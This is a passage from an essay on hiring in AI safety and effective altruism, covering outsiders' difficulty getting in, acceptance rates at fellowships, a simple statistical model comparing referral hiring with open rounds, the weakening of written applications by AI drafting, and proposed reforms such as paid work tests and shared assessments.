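Accounts by rejected applicants have the opposite problem, because people who write about rejection are probably more frustrated than those who just take another job. They also rarely know who got the place or why, so their accounts are weak evidence of why they were rejected, though good evidence of the burden the process put on them.

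### Experienced professionals and "context"

One organiser, who has talked to dozens of experienced professionals at EAGx conferences, thinks many fail early in hiring because they lack "context", meaning familiarity with the concepts, people and history that insiders know. A highly skilled newcomer told the organiser that they had applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and failed at the first stage without understanding why. After going to an EA Global conference, the newcomer said the rejection now made sense.

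The organiser's guide to acquiring context includes books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the effects of FTX's collapse, and why many AI safety organisations now keep their distance from effective altruism. One reader thought the list was too long and persuaded the organiser to remove an entry. The organiser thinks context matters most for strategy, fundraising, management and theoretical research, and less for information security or interpretability.

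Employers have practical reasons to want recruits who are already familiar with AI safety. A manager who has to keep arguing with a recruit about whether advanced AI is dangerous will get less done. But experienced people disagree about how long newcomers need to catch up. In one set of interviews, several people thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas good professional judgement takes years to develop. An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, said some senior jobs require much more knowledge of the field. A venture capitalist might have the right skills for grantmaking, for example, but would still need to know the strengths and weaknesses of competing approaches to AI safety.

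If people can learn the context in a few weeks, an employer who rejects them for lacking it is giving up scarce experience to avoid a little training. The requirement makes more sense for grantmakers, who use that context to decide what to fund.

Context can also be hard to get without already having some. A hardware engineer who had spent 5 to 15 hours a week for two years on a career transition found this hardest at the beginning, because career advisers and EAGx conferences also expected some context. Insiders can also be ignorant about other fields. Several people told a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety. The worker replied that public health staff constantly make decisions about new problems with too little information.

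Nobody seems to have measured how often employers reject people for lack of context. Employers rarely explain early rejections, so attributing one to lack of context is partly guesswork. An applicant who lost to better competitors could get the same unexplained rejection.

### Six months without a contract

In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes trying to move from freelance web design into AI safety. In six months she did two substantial projects as a volunteer, including a complete redesign of one organisation's website. She also took courses, sought career advice and attended EA Global in London. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no paid contract.

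Many of the people who replied had similar stories. One had taken four BlueDot courses and was volunteering at conferences. Another had been unemployed for 15 months and had spent more than six of them looking for an operations job. But a communications specialist with over 20 years' experience, who had already worked for AI safety organisations, doubted there was a shortage of people like her. She thought it was good news for the field if better-qualified people were filling the jobs.

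Another participant compared AI safety to publishing, where many people compete for few jobs, and thought people should stop saying the field lacks generalists. Both descriptions can be accurate, because organisations may get hundreds of applications from committed beginners and still fail to find an experienced head of operations who understands the field.

Marais also questioned the common advice to write publicly, which seemed to her a poor use of time for an operations specialist. An essay on AI risk is little evidence that someone can run a payroll. Ben West, who was hiring generalists, agreed that candidates should instead demonstrate success at the work they want to do. This partly overlaps with the advice of the leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed, who also recommended building useful things and showing them to people.

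West had trouble describing the people he wanted. If he advertised for a "highly skilled generalist", he would mostly learn which applicants were confident. If he required experience in the same job, he would exclude people who could learn it. Asking for referrals from people whose standards he knew would avoid both problems, but he acknowledged that it would exclude anyone outside his circle. An employer can therefore end up with a closed hiring round without wanting to favour friends, because "highly skilled" means something precise only to people who have worked together.

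### What the attempt costs

In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded 22 hours on a MATS application that did not lead to an offer: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular streams, two on a coding test and three on a work test. If every attempt took that long and had a 7% chance of success, an applicant would spend over 300 hours per offer on average. In practice, later applications take less time, and yeedrag recommends reusing the MATS answers elsewhere.

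Hiring can take even longer. Of the 18 experienced professionals who also described employers' caution in interviews, one went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the 18 no longer felt able to keep investing in the attempt.

Long unpaid transitions favour people with savings or a partner's salary. *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former Russian-language editor, calls such support a subsidy. One person who replied to Marais said a career mentor was leaving the field because she needed to earn money for her family. Marais wondered whether some of this selection was appropriate, since a field with few donors needs people who can tolerate uncertainty. But someone with wealthy parents may tolerate uncertainty only because failure would do them little harm.

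No published figures show how an applicant's class or family income affects their chances. About 30% of the people in the 2024 survey who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. This suggests a privileged group, but the movement also recruits heavily at those universities, and employers may value their graduates' skills.

Few rejected applicants find out what went wrong. One senior professional had an interviewer who explained which skills were missing, arranged a second call and offered introductions. That professional considered such help normal, but someone else replied that it happens only in a minority of cases. The usual excuse is the number of applicants. This is reasonable at the first stage, where spending ten minutes on feedback for each of 600 people would take 100 hours, but much weaker when only five candidates remain.

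Without feedback, applicants also don't learn when they were rejected for reasons unrelated to ability. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that some people fail because they cannot get a visa or be in the required place at the required time. If they receive the same rejection letter as everyone else, they may give up on research instead of looking for a remote programme.

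### An organisation that wanted her work but not her

The most detailed complaint about unpaid work comes from *The Cost of a Closed Loop*, by a pseudonymous product designer who works on AI and animal welfare. She writes that an AI safety organisation rejected her three times in nine months, but its fundraising material featured a product she had made. The organisation's leader then asked her to volunteer as a graphic designer, a different job from hers, for a project the organisation was supporting.

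She also describes a programme that rejected her, then offered her a place when she asked for feedback, without explaining the change. She does not name the organisations, to avoid singling anyone out, so they cannot give their side. Other applicants might have been better even if the product was good, and the leader might have thought that volunteering would help her, but neither would justify using someone's work to raise money and then offering her only unpaid work. She could afford to work for free, but someone who could not would have had no way in.

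Nobody has counted how many people do unpaid work or how many of them get a job from it. Marais had heard rumours of exploitation and thought the risk came from combining a need for free work with an expectation of sacrifice. Several people suggest short paid contracts instead, such as one to improve an employer's recruitment process.

### Gender, age and politics

The designer blames her rejections partly on her gender. When another AI safety organisation turned her down for a design job, she counted two women among the 31 technical staff on its website, leaving out two executives. The organisation that had asked her to volunteer had two women among 12 fellows. In the 2024 survey, 26% of the effective altruism community were women. If each group were a random sample of that community, the chance of two or fewer women would be about 35% for the 12 fellows and less than 1% for the 31 staff.

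The second count is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show discrimination in hiring. Fewer women than men may have applied for technical jobs or had the training for them. She also looked at that page because she had just been rejected, so the organisation is not a typical one. MATS's records are better evidence because they include unsuccessful applicants. In the latest cohort, the gap between men and women was small and within the margin of error.

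*The Cost of a Closed Loop* also argues that referrals keep the movement male, because three in four people refer someone of their own gender. If that held equally for men and women, a community that was 70% male would produce referrals that were 60% male (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), and the community would become less male over time. The argument works only if men favour men more strongly than women favour women. This may well be true where most people's contacts are men. In the Malawi experiment, men named few women unless asked to.

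The evidence of age discrimination is also mostly testimony. One participant in the discussion of context said that young people in effective altruism often assume older people are closed-minded and hard to work with. At a BlueDot session on generalist careers, many of the people who asked questions believed they had experienced ageism. In the discussion of Marais's post, West worried that advertising a job as "senior" would put off talented young people and attract old people without talent. When challenged, he said he had over 20 years' experience himself and wanted a word that meant skilled without implying age.

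Someone who had just turned 50 disagreed that age was a barrier. They had to learn both the subject and how people in the community talk, but found the move no harder than other changes of field and thought people were open to new ideas. They also acknowledged that some organisations hire people much like their founders or struggle to make use of experienced professionals.

The average age in the 2024 survey was 32, up from 27 in 2014. Showing whether employers reject older people unfairly would also require the ages of applicants. Employers may reject an older applicant out of prejudice, or because the applicant lacks context, expects a higher salary or is unwilling to move. The applicant would usually get the same short email in each case.

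There is even less evidence about political outlook. The participant who complained of ageism also thought that newcomers have to signal left-leaning politics and atheism, neither of which has any logical connection to AI safety. In the survey, 70% of respondents leaned left and 4.5% leaned right. The 50-year-old had felt uncomfortable as the only person in the room with different views, but came to realise that this did not mean being unwelcome. The movement's leftward lean could also reflect who takes an interest in it, and no one has compared how left-wing and right-wing applicants fare.

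### Accounts from Africa, Asia and Latin America

*On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety* calls access to networks the hardest barrier because individuals can't remove it themselves. A foreign applicant whose degree counts for little can demonstrate skill by building an evaluation tool, but someone who watches a conference online misses the conversations after the talks. The author, who had 15 years' experience in Russian-language media and now lives in the United States, says the post describes one person's view.

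The same author thinks that readers may mistake an unfamiliar style for bad reasoning. AI safety researchers like writers to list their assumptions and state how confident they are. In other traditions, writers earn authority by bringing the material together into a clear conclusion, which a reader in Berkeley might find overconfident. Nobody seems to have tested this in AI safety hiring, though an employer could do so by having reviewers mark the same argument written in both styles.

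In *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, someone who helps run AI safety courses in Ibadan, Nigeria, describes having almost no funding or community. A reader replied with a list of African researchers and organisations, one of which was new to the organiser, who then agreed that part of the problem was that existing work was hard to see. The exchange probably did more for the organiser's network than months of applications would have, but it depended on the right reader noticing the post.

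Another African, who was trying to enter AI policy, reported repeated rejections from fellowships and mentoring programmes and wondered whether location was a factor. It may have been, but programmes also reject most applicants from London and Berkeley. To show whether location matters, programmes would have to publish acceptance rates by country for applicants with similar test scores.

*Working in AI safety policy from a third world country* (lamparita, 2026) asks whether a Latin American has to emigrate to have much influence, since many important policy jobs explicitly require US citizenship. A Brazilian who mapped Latin America's AI safety work in 2026 found a community of about 200 people in Buenos Aires that teaches courses and publishes research, but no university laboratory in the region working on the main technical safety problems. Two of the region's best-known training programmes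 had closed. People who learn the subject there still mostly have to leave to get a job.

A recruiter from the Philippines gives a more hopeful account. Moving to Britain took her six to eight months, while some colleagues needed only two months. She later got a job running hiring rounds at an effective altruism charity, though she had never managed a whole round before. To prepare, she read four books on recruitment in two weeks and consulted experts. She had already worked for another organisation in the movement, so she was not entirely an outsider. When a reader asked about luck, she mentioned learning English early and winning scholarships to good schools. She advises people to treat a weak passport as a fact to plan around, which is useful to an individual but does not make the system fairer.

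### Many applicants for few places

Nearly all these people did what insiders advised and then could not find out why it hadn't worked. Competition could explain much of this without any bias against outsiders. According to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. It accepted about 7% of those who completed every stage in 2025.

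Competition may since have levelled off. A commenter on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship* guessed that acceptance rates had stayed about the same for two years because programmes had grown along with interest. Pivotal, for example, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. MATS's rate of 5.7% for summer 2026 fits that guess. Even so, an applicant who is twice as likely as average to succeed has only about an 11% chance at a programme with that rate. If she applies to five, she has about a 55% chance of getting no offers, and a higher one if the programmes tend to prefer the same people.

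Competition and disadvantage can also occur together. Suppose an outsider is 80% as likely as an equally able insider to pass each of three stages. The outsider's chance of an offer will be about half the insider's, perhaps 2.9% instead of 5.7%. After ten applications, the outsider has a 74% chance of having no offers and the insider a 56% chance. Each will probably have received only rejections, so neither can tell from experience whether the process was fair.

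## Weighing efficient screening against closure

A hiring process that is unfair to outsiders may still be the best an employer can do, and there are serious arguments for and against hiring people one already knows.

An employer who has worked with Owen for a year knows how he reacts when an experiment fails, which no interview would reveal. If supervisors are scarce and the work is urgent, it makes little sense to spend two months assessing strangers and still know less about the person chosen than about Owen. Open rounds also take up a lot of applicants' time. *New talent is coming to AI safety* gives the example of 500 people who each spend four hours applying for one job. People who don't get the job spend 1,996 of those 2,000 hours. Even if AI wrote 90% of the applications with almost no human effort, the rest would still take 200 hours.

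On the other hand, an employer knows only a small fraction of the people who could do the job, and knows them partly because of where they studied, where they live and whom they get on with. The best of several hundred strangers may well be better than the best of five acquaintances. An employer that never advertises is unlikely to find out whether it missed someone better, because the people it overlooked do their good work elsewhere or leave the field.

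### Five known people or a hundred strangers

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Ability is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as in the earlier example of Ruth and Owen, and the employer hires the applicant it rates highest. That person's expected ability is *r* × *m*, where *r* is the correlation between the employer's ratings and true ability, and *m* is the average highest ability in a random sample the size of the applicant pool. *m* is 1.163 for 5 applicants and 2.508 for 100. A pool of 100 is realistic, since one hiring manager at 80,000 Hours reported between 91 and 137 applicants in each of five rounds, in a reply to Ball's *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* (2025).

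Owen's trusted reference correlated with ability at about 0.894. An employer who knows five candidates that well can expect the one it rates highest to have an ability of 0.894 × 1.163 = 1.04. To do better with 100 strangers, the employer needs screening that correlates with ability above 1.04/2.508, or about 0.41. If the known candidates are half a standard deviation better on average, perhaps because a selective fellowship chose them, the expected ability of the top-rated one rises to 1.54 and the threshold to 0.61.

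*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates how well common hiring methods predict job performance. Its figures are mostly lower than older ones, which were overcorrected for range restriction. The last column applies the new figures to the model.

| Screening method | Correlation with performance | Expected ability of the best-rated of 100 strangers |
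|---|---|---|
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Work test | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| Average for combinations of up to five methods | 0.47 | 1.18 |

An employer that asks every candidate the same planned questions would do about as well choosing from 100 strangers as from five people it knows, but one that just chats to them would do much worse. None of these methods reaches a correlation of 0.61 with performance. But performance depends on more than ability, so the correlations probably understate how well each method measures ability.

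The figure of 0.894 for known people is also generous. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites a senior researcher's retrospective ratings of how promising 60 junior AI safety researchers were. The ratings hardly changed on average, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If insiders' judgements correlate only 0.6 with ability, the person they rate highest of five known people will average 0.70 standard deviations above the mean. The open round then needs a correlation of 0.28 to match that, or 0.48 if the known people start half a standard deviation ahead.

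The number of people an employer knows matters too. With 20 well-known candidates instead of five, the best averages 1.67, and the threshold for 100 strangers rises to 0.67. A closed round therefore makes most sense for a well-connected employer whose contacts have already done similar work. One participant in the discussion of Ball's post made the same exception, but thought open rounds were best for over 90% of roles.

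Employers can also consider both groups. An employer could, for example, give 100 strangers a structured interview, allow for the weaker evidence about them, and hire whoever from either group then has the highest expected ability.

| Candidates considered | Known people no better on average | Known people half a standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| 5 known people | 1.04 | 1.54 |
| 100 strangers | 1.05 | 1.05 |
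| Both | 1.30 | 1.61 |

In the first case, a stranger gets the job just over half the time, and the employer gains a good deal by looking at both groups. In the second, a stranger gets it about a fifth of the time, and the gain is small. The value of advertising therefore depends heavily on how much better the known people are, and an employer that hires only from that group can't measure this.

### The cost of a round and the cost of a mistake

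Ball wrote the post after applying for about 25 jobs in the effective altruism movement, each of which had attracted hundreds of candidates. She argued that employers waste money on open hiring rounds, which she estimated cost about $20,000 each. For a communications job, she would take 10 to 15 names from a shared directory of people looking for work, interview a handful and make an offer.

Someone from an organisation that supports careers in animal advocacy replied that the largest cost is a bad hire, at three to five times the cost of a hiring round, and that hiring through networks makes one more likely. Ball answered that the savings from skipping the round would cover the bad hires unless they happened more than 15 to 20% of the time. But open rounds produce bad hires too, so only the additional ones from closed hiring should count. If a bad hire costs as much as three to five rounds,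 skipping the round saves money unless it raises the chance of a bad hire by more than 20 to 33 percentage points. That would be a very large increase, so these figures support Ball's position.

They leave out the more ordinary loss from hiring someone adequate when someone much better would have applied. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, leaders of effective altruism organisations estimated how much money would make them as willing to hire their second choice as their first in a typical hiring round. The average was $88,737 for a junior job and $455,278 for a senior one, although the medians were lower, at $50,000 and $225,000. If those values are roughly right, a $20,000 hiring round is cheap by comparison.

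But they are probably too high. Only 25 people took part in the survey, and some found the questions hard to understand. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the averages imply a first choice working about two-thirds of full time is worth as much as a second choice working full time. He also doubted that the same candidate would win if the round were run again with different questions. The model supports his doubt. If an employer rates 100 strangers with a correlation of 0.42, its first choice is on average only 0.15 standard deviations better than its second, and is the better of the two about 55% of the time.

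A fairer test is how much the wider search adds. In the model, considering strangers as well as known people raises expected ability by 0.26 standard deviations if the two groups are equally good. An extra $20,000 is then worth spending if one standard deviation of ability is worth more than about $78,000 over the time the recruit stays. If the known people are half a standard deviation better, the gain falls to 0.07 and the break-even value rises to around $280,000. One standard deviation could easily be worth more than $280,000 in a senior research post, but might be worth less than $78,000 in a one-year junior post.

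Neither side had data that could settle the question. Both got studies from chatbots, and the studies had conflicting results. The careers organisation found that employers had re-advertised 18% of the jobs it considered high-impact and 2.5% of the others. This suggests that important posts are hard to fill, but it doesn't show which hiring method fills them better. Both sides also had an interest in the answer. Ball was a frustrated applicant, and she noted that the other person's organisation relies on there being gaps to fill. The other person replied that the organisation would benefit from more hiring through networks, and so was arguing against its own interest.

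Leaving a job empty also has drawbacks, which employers who fear hiring mistakes may underestimate. In a response to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, someone who had worked in regulated financial services said that firms there accept occasional bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about unfilled posts.

### Costs that fall on the rest of the field

An employer that hires a friend of a friend benefits from a quick, safe choice. If many employers do the same, the field may end up with people who think alike, and no single employer has much reason to prevent that.

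Suppose each of five research teams has a 30% chance of missing a flaw in a popular method. If they judge it independently, all five will miss the flaw about 0.2% of the time. If they share one opinion half the time and judge independently otherwise, that rises to about 15%.

Transformer's article on the field's insularity gives a possible example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to the subject ignored mainstream conferences and reinvented existing methods. The field can change direction, though. In the week the article appeared, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some mechanistic interpretability work.

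Close ties also make criticism harder. One person who joined the effective altruism community through a job argued in 2022 that people are slower to notice mistakes by those they like, and reluctant to point them out. This person was confident that relying too much on personal connections is harmful, but much less sure that the community relied on them more than others do. Job applicants have another reason to stay silent. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an interviewee described withholding criticism of an organisation's hiring process because that organisation might later act as a reference.

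Conflicts of interest can arise between funders and the groups they pay. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, which it names as its own primary funder, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI in under two years. METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and from the companies whose models it evaluates. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such ties in good faith. Even so, a government deciding whether to trust a safety evaluation may wonder how freely the evaluator could criticise a former employer. Transformer's criticisms are somewhat more credible because its funding could have made it gentler on this subject.

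Defenders of close networks reply that the work cannot wait. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Academic gatekeeping also has faults. Overworked reviewers increasingly hand papers to ChatGPT, a practice that one major machine learning conference has condemned.

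These are good reasons to publish quickly online, where anyone can read and criticise the work, but weaker reasons to hire from a small circle. Shared purpose is a better reason to hire that way, since a team that agrees on the danger can get on with its research. But as the 2022 critic pointed out, people can care about a mission without belonging to the community that first took it up.

Open hiring would remove only some of these drawbacks. It would not give METR more funders, and an employer that advertises widely but selects for familiar opinions will still end up with staff who think alike.

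### When applications stop being informative

The first table assumed that an employer could interview all 100 strangers. Most employers read written applications first and interview only a few people, and AI has made those applications less informative. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal with their bid. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who tailored their proposals were more likely to complete the job. Once AI could do the tailoring, it no longer predicted which workers would complete the job.

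Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers lost almost nothing, because wages fell by 5%. An AI safety non-profit with a fixed salary scale would get weaker recruits without saving on wages. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) used data from the same kind of site and found that employers began giving cover letters less weight within six months of an AI writing tool's arrival.

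Galdin and Silbert estimate that, before AI, tailoring had a correlation of 0.55 with ability. Suppose that an employer screens 100 strangers and gives the best ten a structured interview, and that errors at the two stages are unrelated.

| First stage | Correlation with ability | Expected ability of the person hired |
|---|---|---|
| Written applications before AI | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Written applications that carry no information | 0 | 0.65 |
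| Supervised work test | 0.33 | 1.16 |

The best of five known people averaged 1.04. AI could therefore make an open round the worse choice instead of the better one, and a supervised test could reverse that. The middle row is an extreme case, since employers can still check the jobs listed on CVs. But recruiters have met applicants whose CVs matched the advertisement suspiciously well and who could not talk about the listed experience on a call.

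### Which reforms are worth the money

Advertising a job while accepting referrals is the reform the model supports most clearly. It lets the employer use what colleagues know about Owen and still gives Ruth a chance. The main drawback is the time needed to assess more people, which AI has increased. GovAI's *Hiring Specialist*, a job advertisement, describes the challenge of choosing 30 people from 15,000 applications. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 1,250 hours. An employer that advertises therefore needs a quick first stage that AI cannot easily fake, or it will go back to relying on referrals to reduce the number of applications.

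A short work test can do that job if someone supervises it. A take-home test now partly measures how well candidates use AI. That may be what the employer wants, but it gives an advantage to candidates with expensive subscriptions. The employer could let everyone use the same tools and ask them afterwards to explain their choices. Paying 100 applicants $50 each for a one-hour test would cost $5,000, a quarter of Ball's figure for a whole round, and would help people who cannot afford to work for nothing. Hiding names from the marker costs almost nothing and prevents the marker from favouring friends, although the estimates from Sackett and colleagues don't show whether it improves selection.

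Using both work tests and structured interviews is safer than relying on either alone. Work tests are not necessarily fairer. In the mostly American studies that Sackett and colleagues reviewed, the average gap between Black and white candidates was 0.67 standard deviations on work tests and 0.23 on structured interviews. Work tests also suit experienced candidates better than people who would learn the skill on the job. Structured interviews are cheap and predict performance better on average, but less consistently. Their correlation with performance is below 0.18 in about one setting in ten, compared with below 0.21 for work tests.

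Good performance is harder to fake in a short paid trial, because a supervisor sees how someone works from day to day. Trials are also the most expensive option. Four-week trials for three finalists at $6,000 each would cost $18,000, not counting supervision, which is the resource employers have least of. People with jobs, children or visa restrictions may be unable to take part. A remote trial of a few days would exclude fewer of them but reveal less about each candidate.

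Some of the employers interviewed by MATS wanted every fellow to leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering research judgement, speed, communication and independence. Each evaluation might take a mentor an hour, and the South African experiments suggest that even a simple form can be useful. But MATS's ratings suggest that mentors may give one general impression under several headings. Asking mentors for examples and publishing the spread of each mentor's ratings would make the forms more useful. The forms would not help an engineer in Nairobi who has never had a mentor.

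Programmes could also refer their strongest rejected applicants to each other. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) argues that fellowships lose good people partly by chance, and suggests letting those who narrowly miss one programme go straight to the second stage of another. Many applicants have already agreed to let organisations share their details. Thomas-Walters reports that Kairos, a non-profit that runs training programmes, is building a database for this purpose called Talent Commons. Shared assessments cost little, and a supervised assessment remains useful even when applicants use AI to write their applications.

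A shared pool could make closure worse if it also spreads rejections. An able applicant with a 30% chance of passing each of five programmes' independent assessments has an 83% chance of passing at least one. If all five programmes rely on a single assessment, her chance is 30%. Organisations should therefore share the names of people who did well and assess everyone else afresh.

Useful rejection letters are the easiest reform. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* offers ready-made text, and one training programme already keeps seven versions for different kinds of applicant. A letter can tell applicants how close they came and whether they applied to the wrong track. This won't improve the current round, but it could keep good people applying. AI can draft the letters, though a person should check the reason given, because a polished but wrong explanation could lead an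 applicant to work on a problem she doesn't have.
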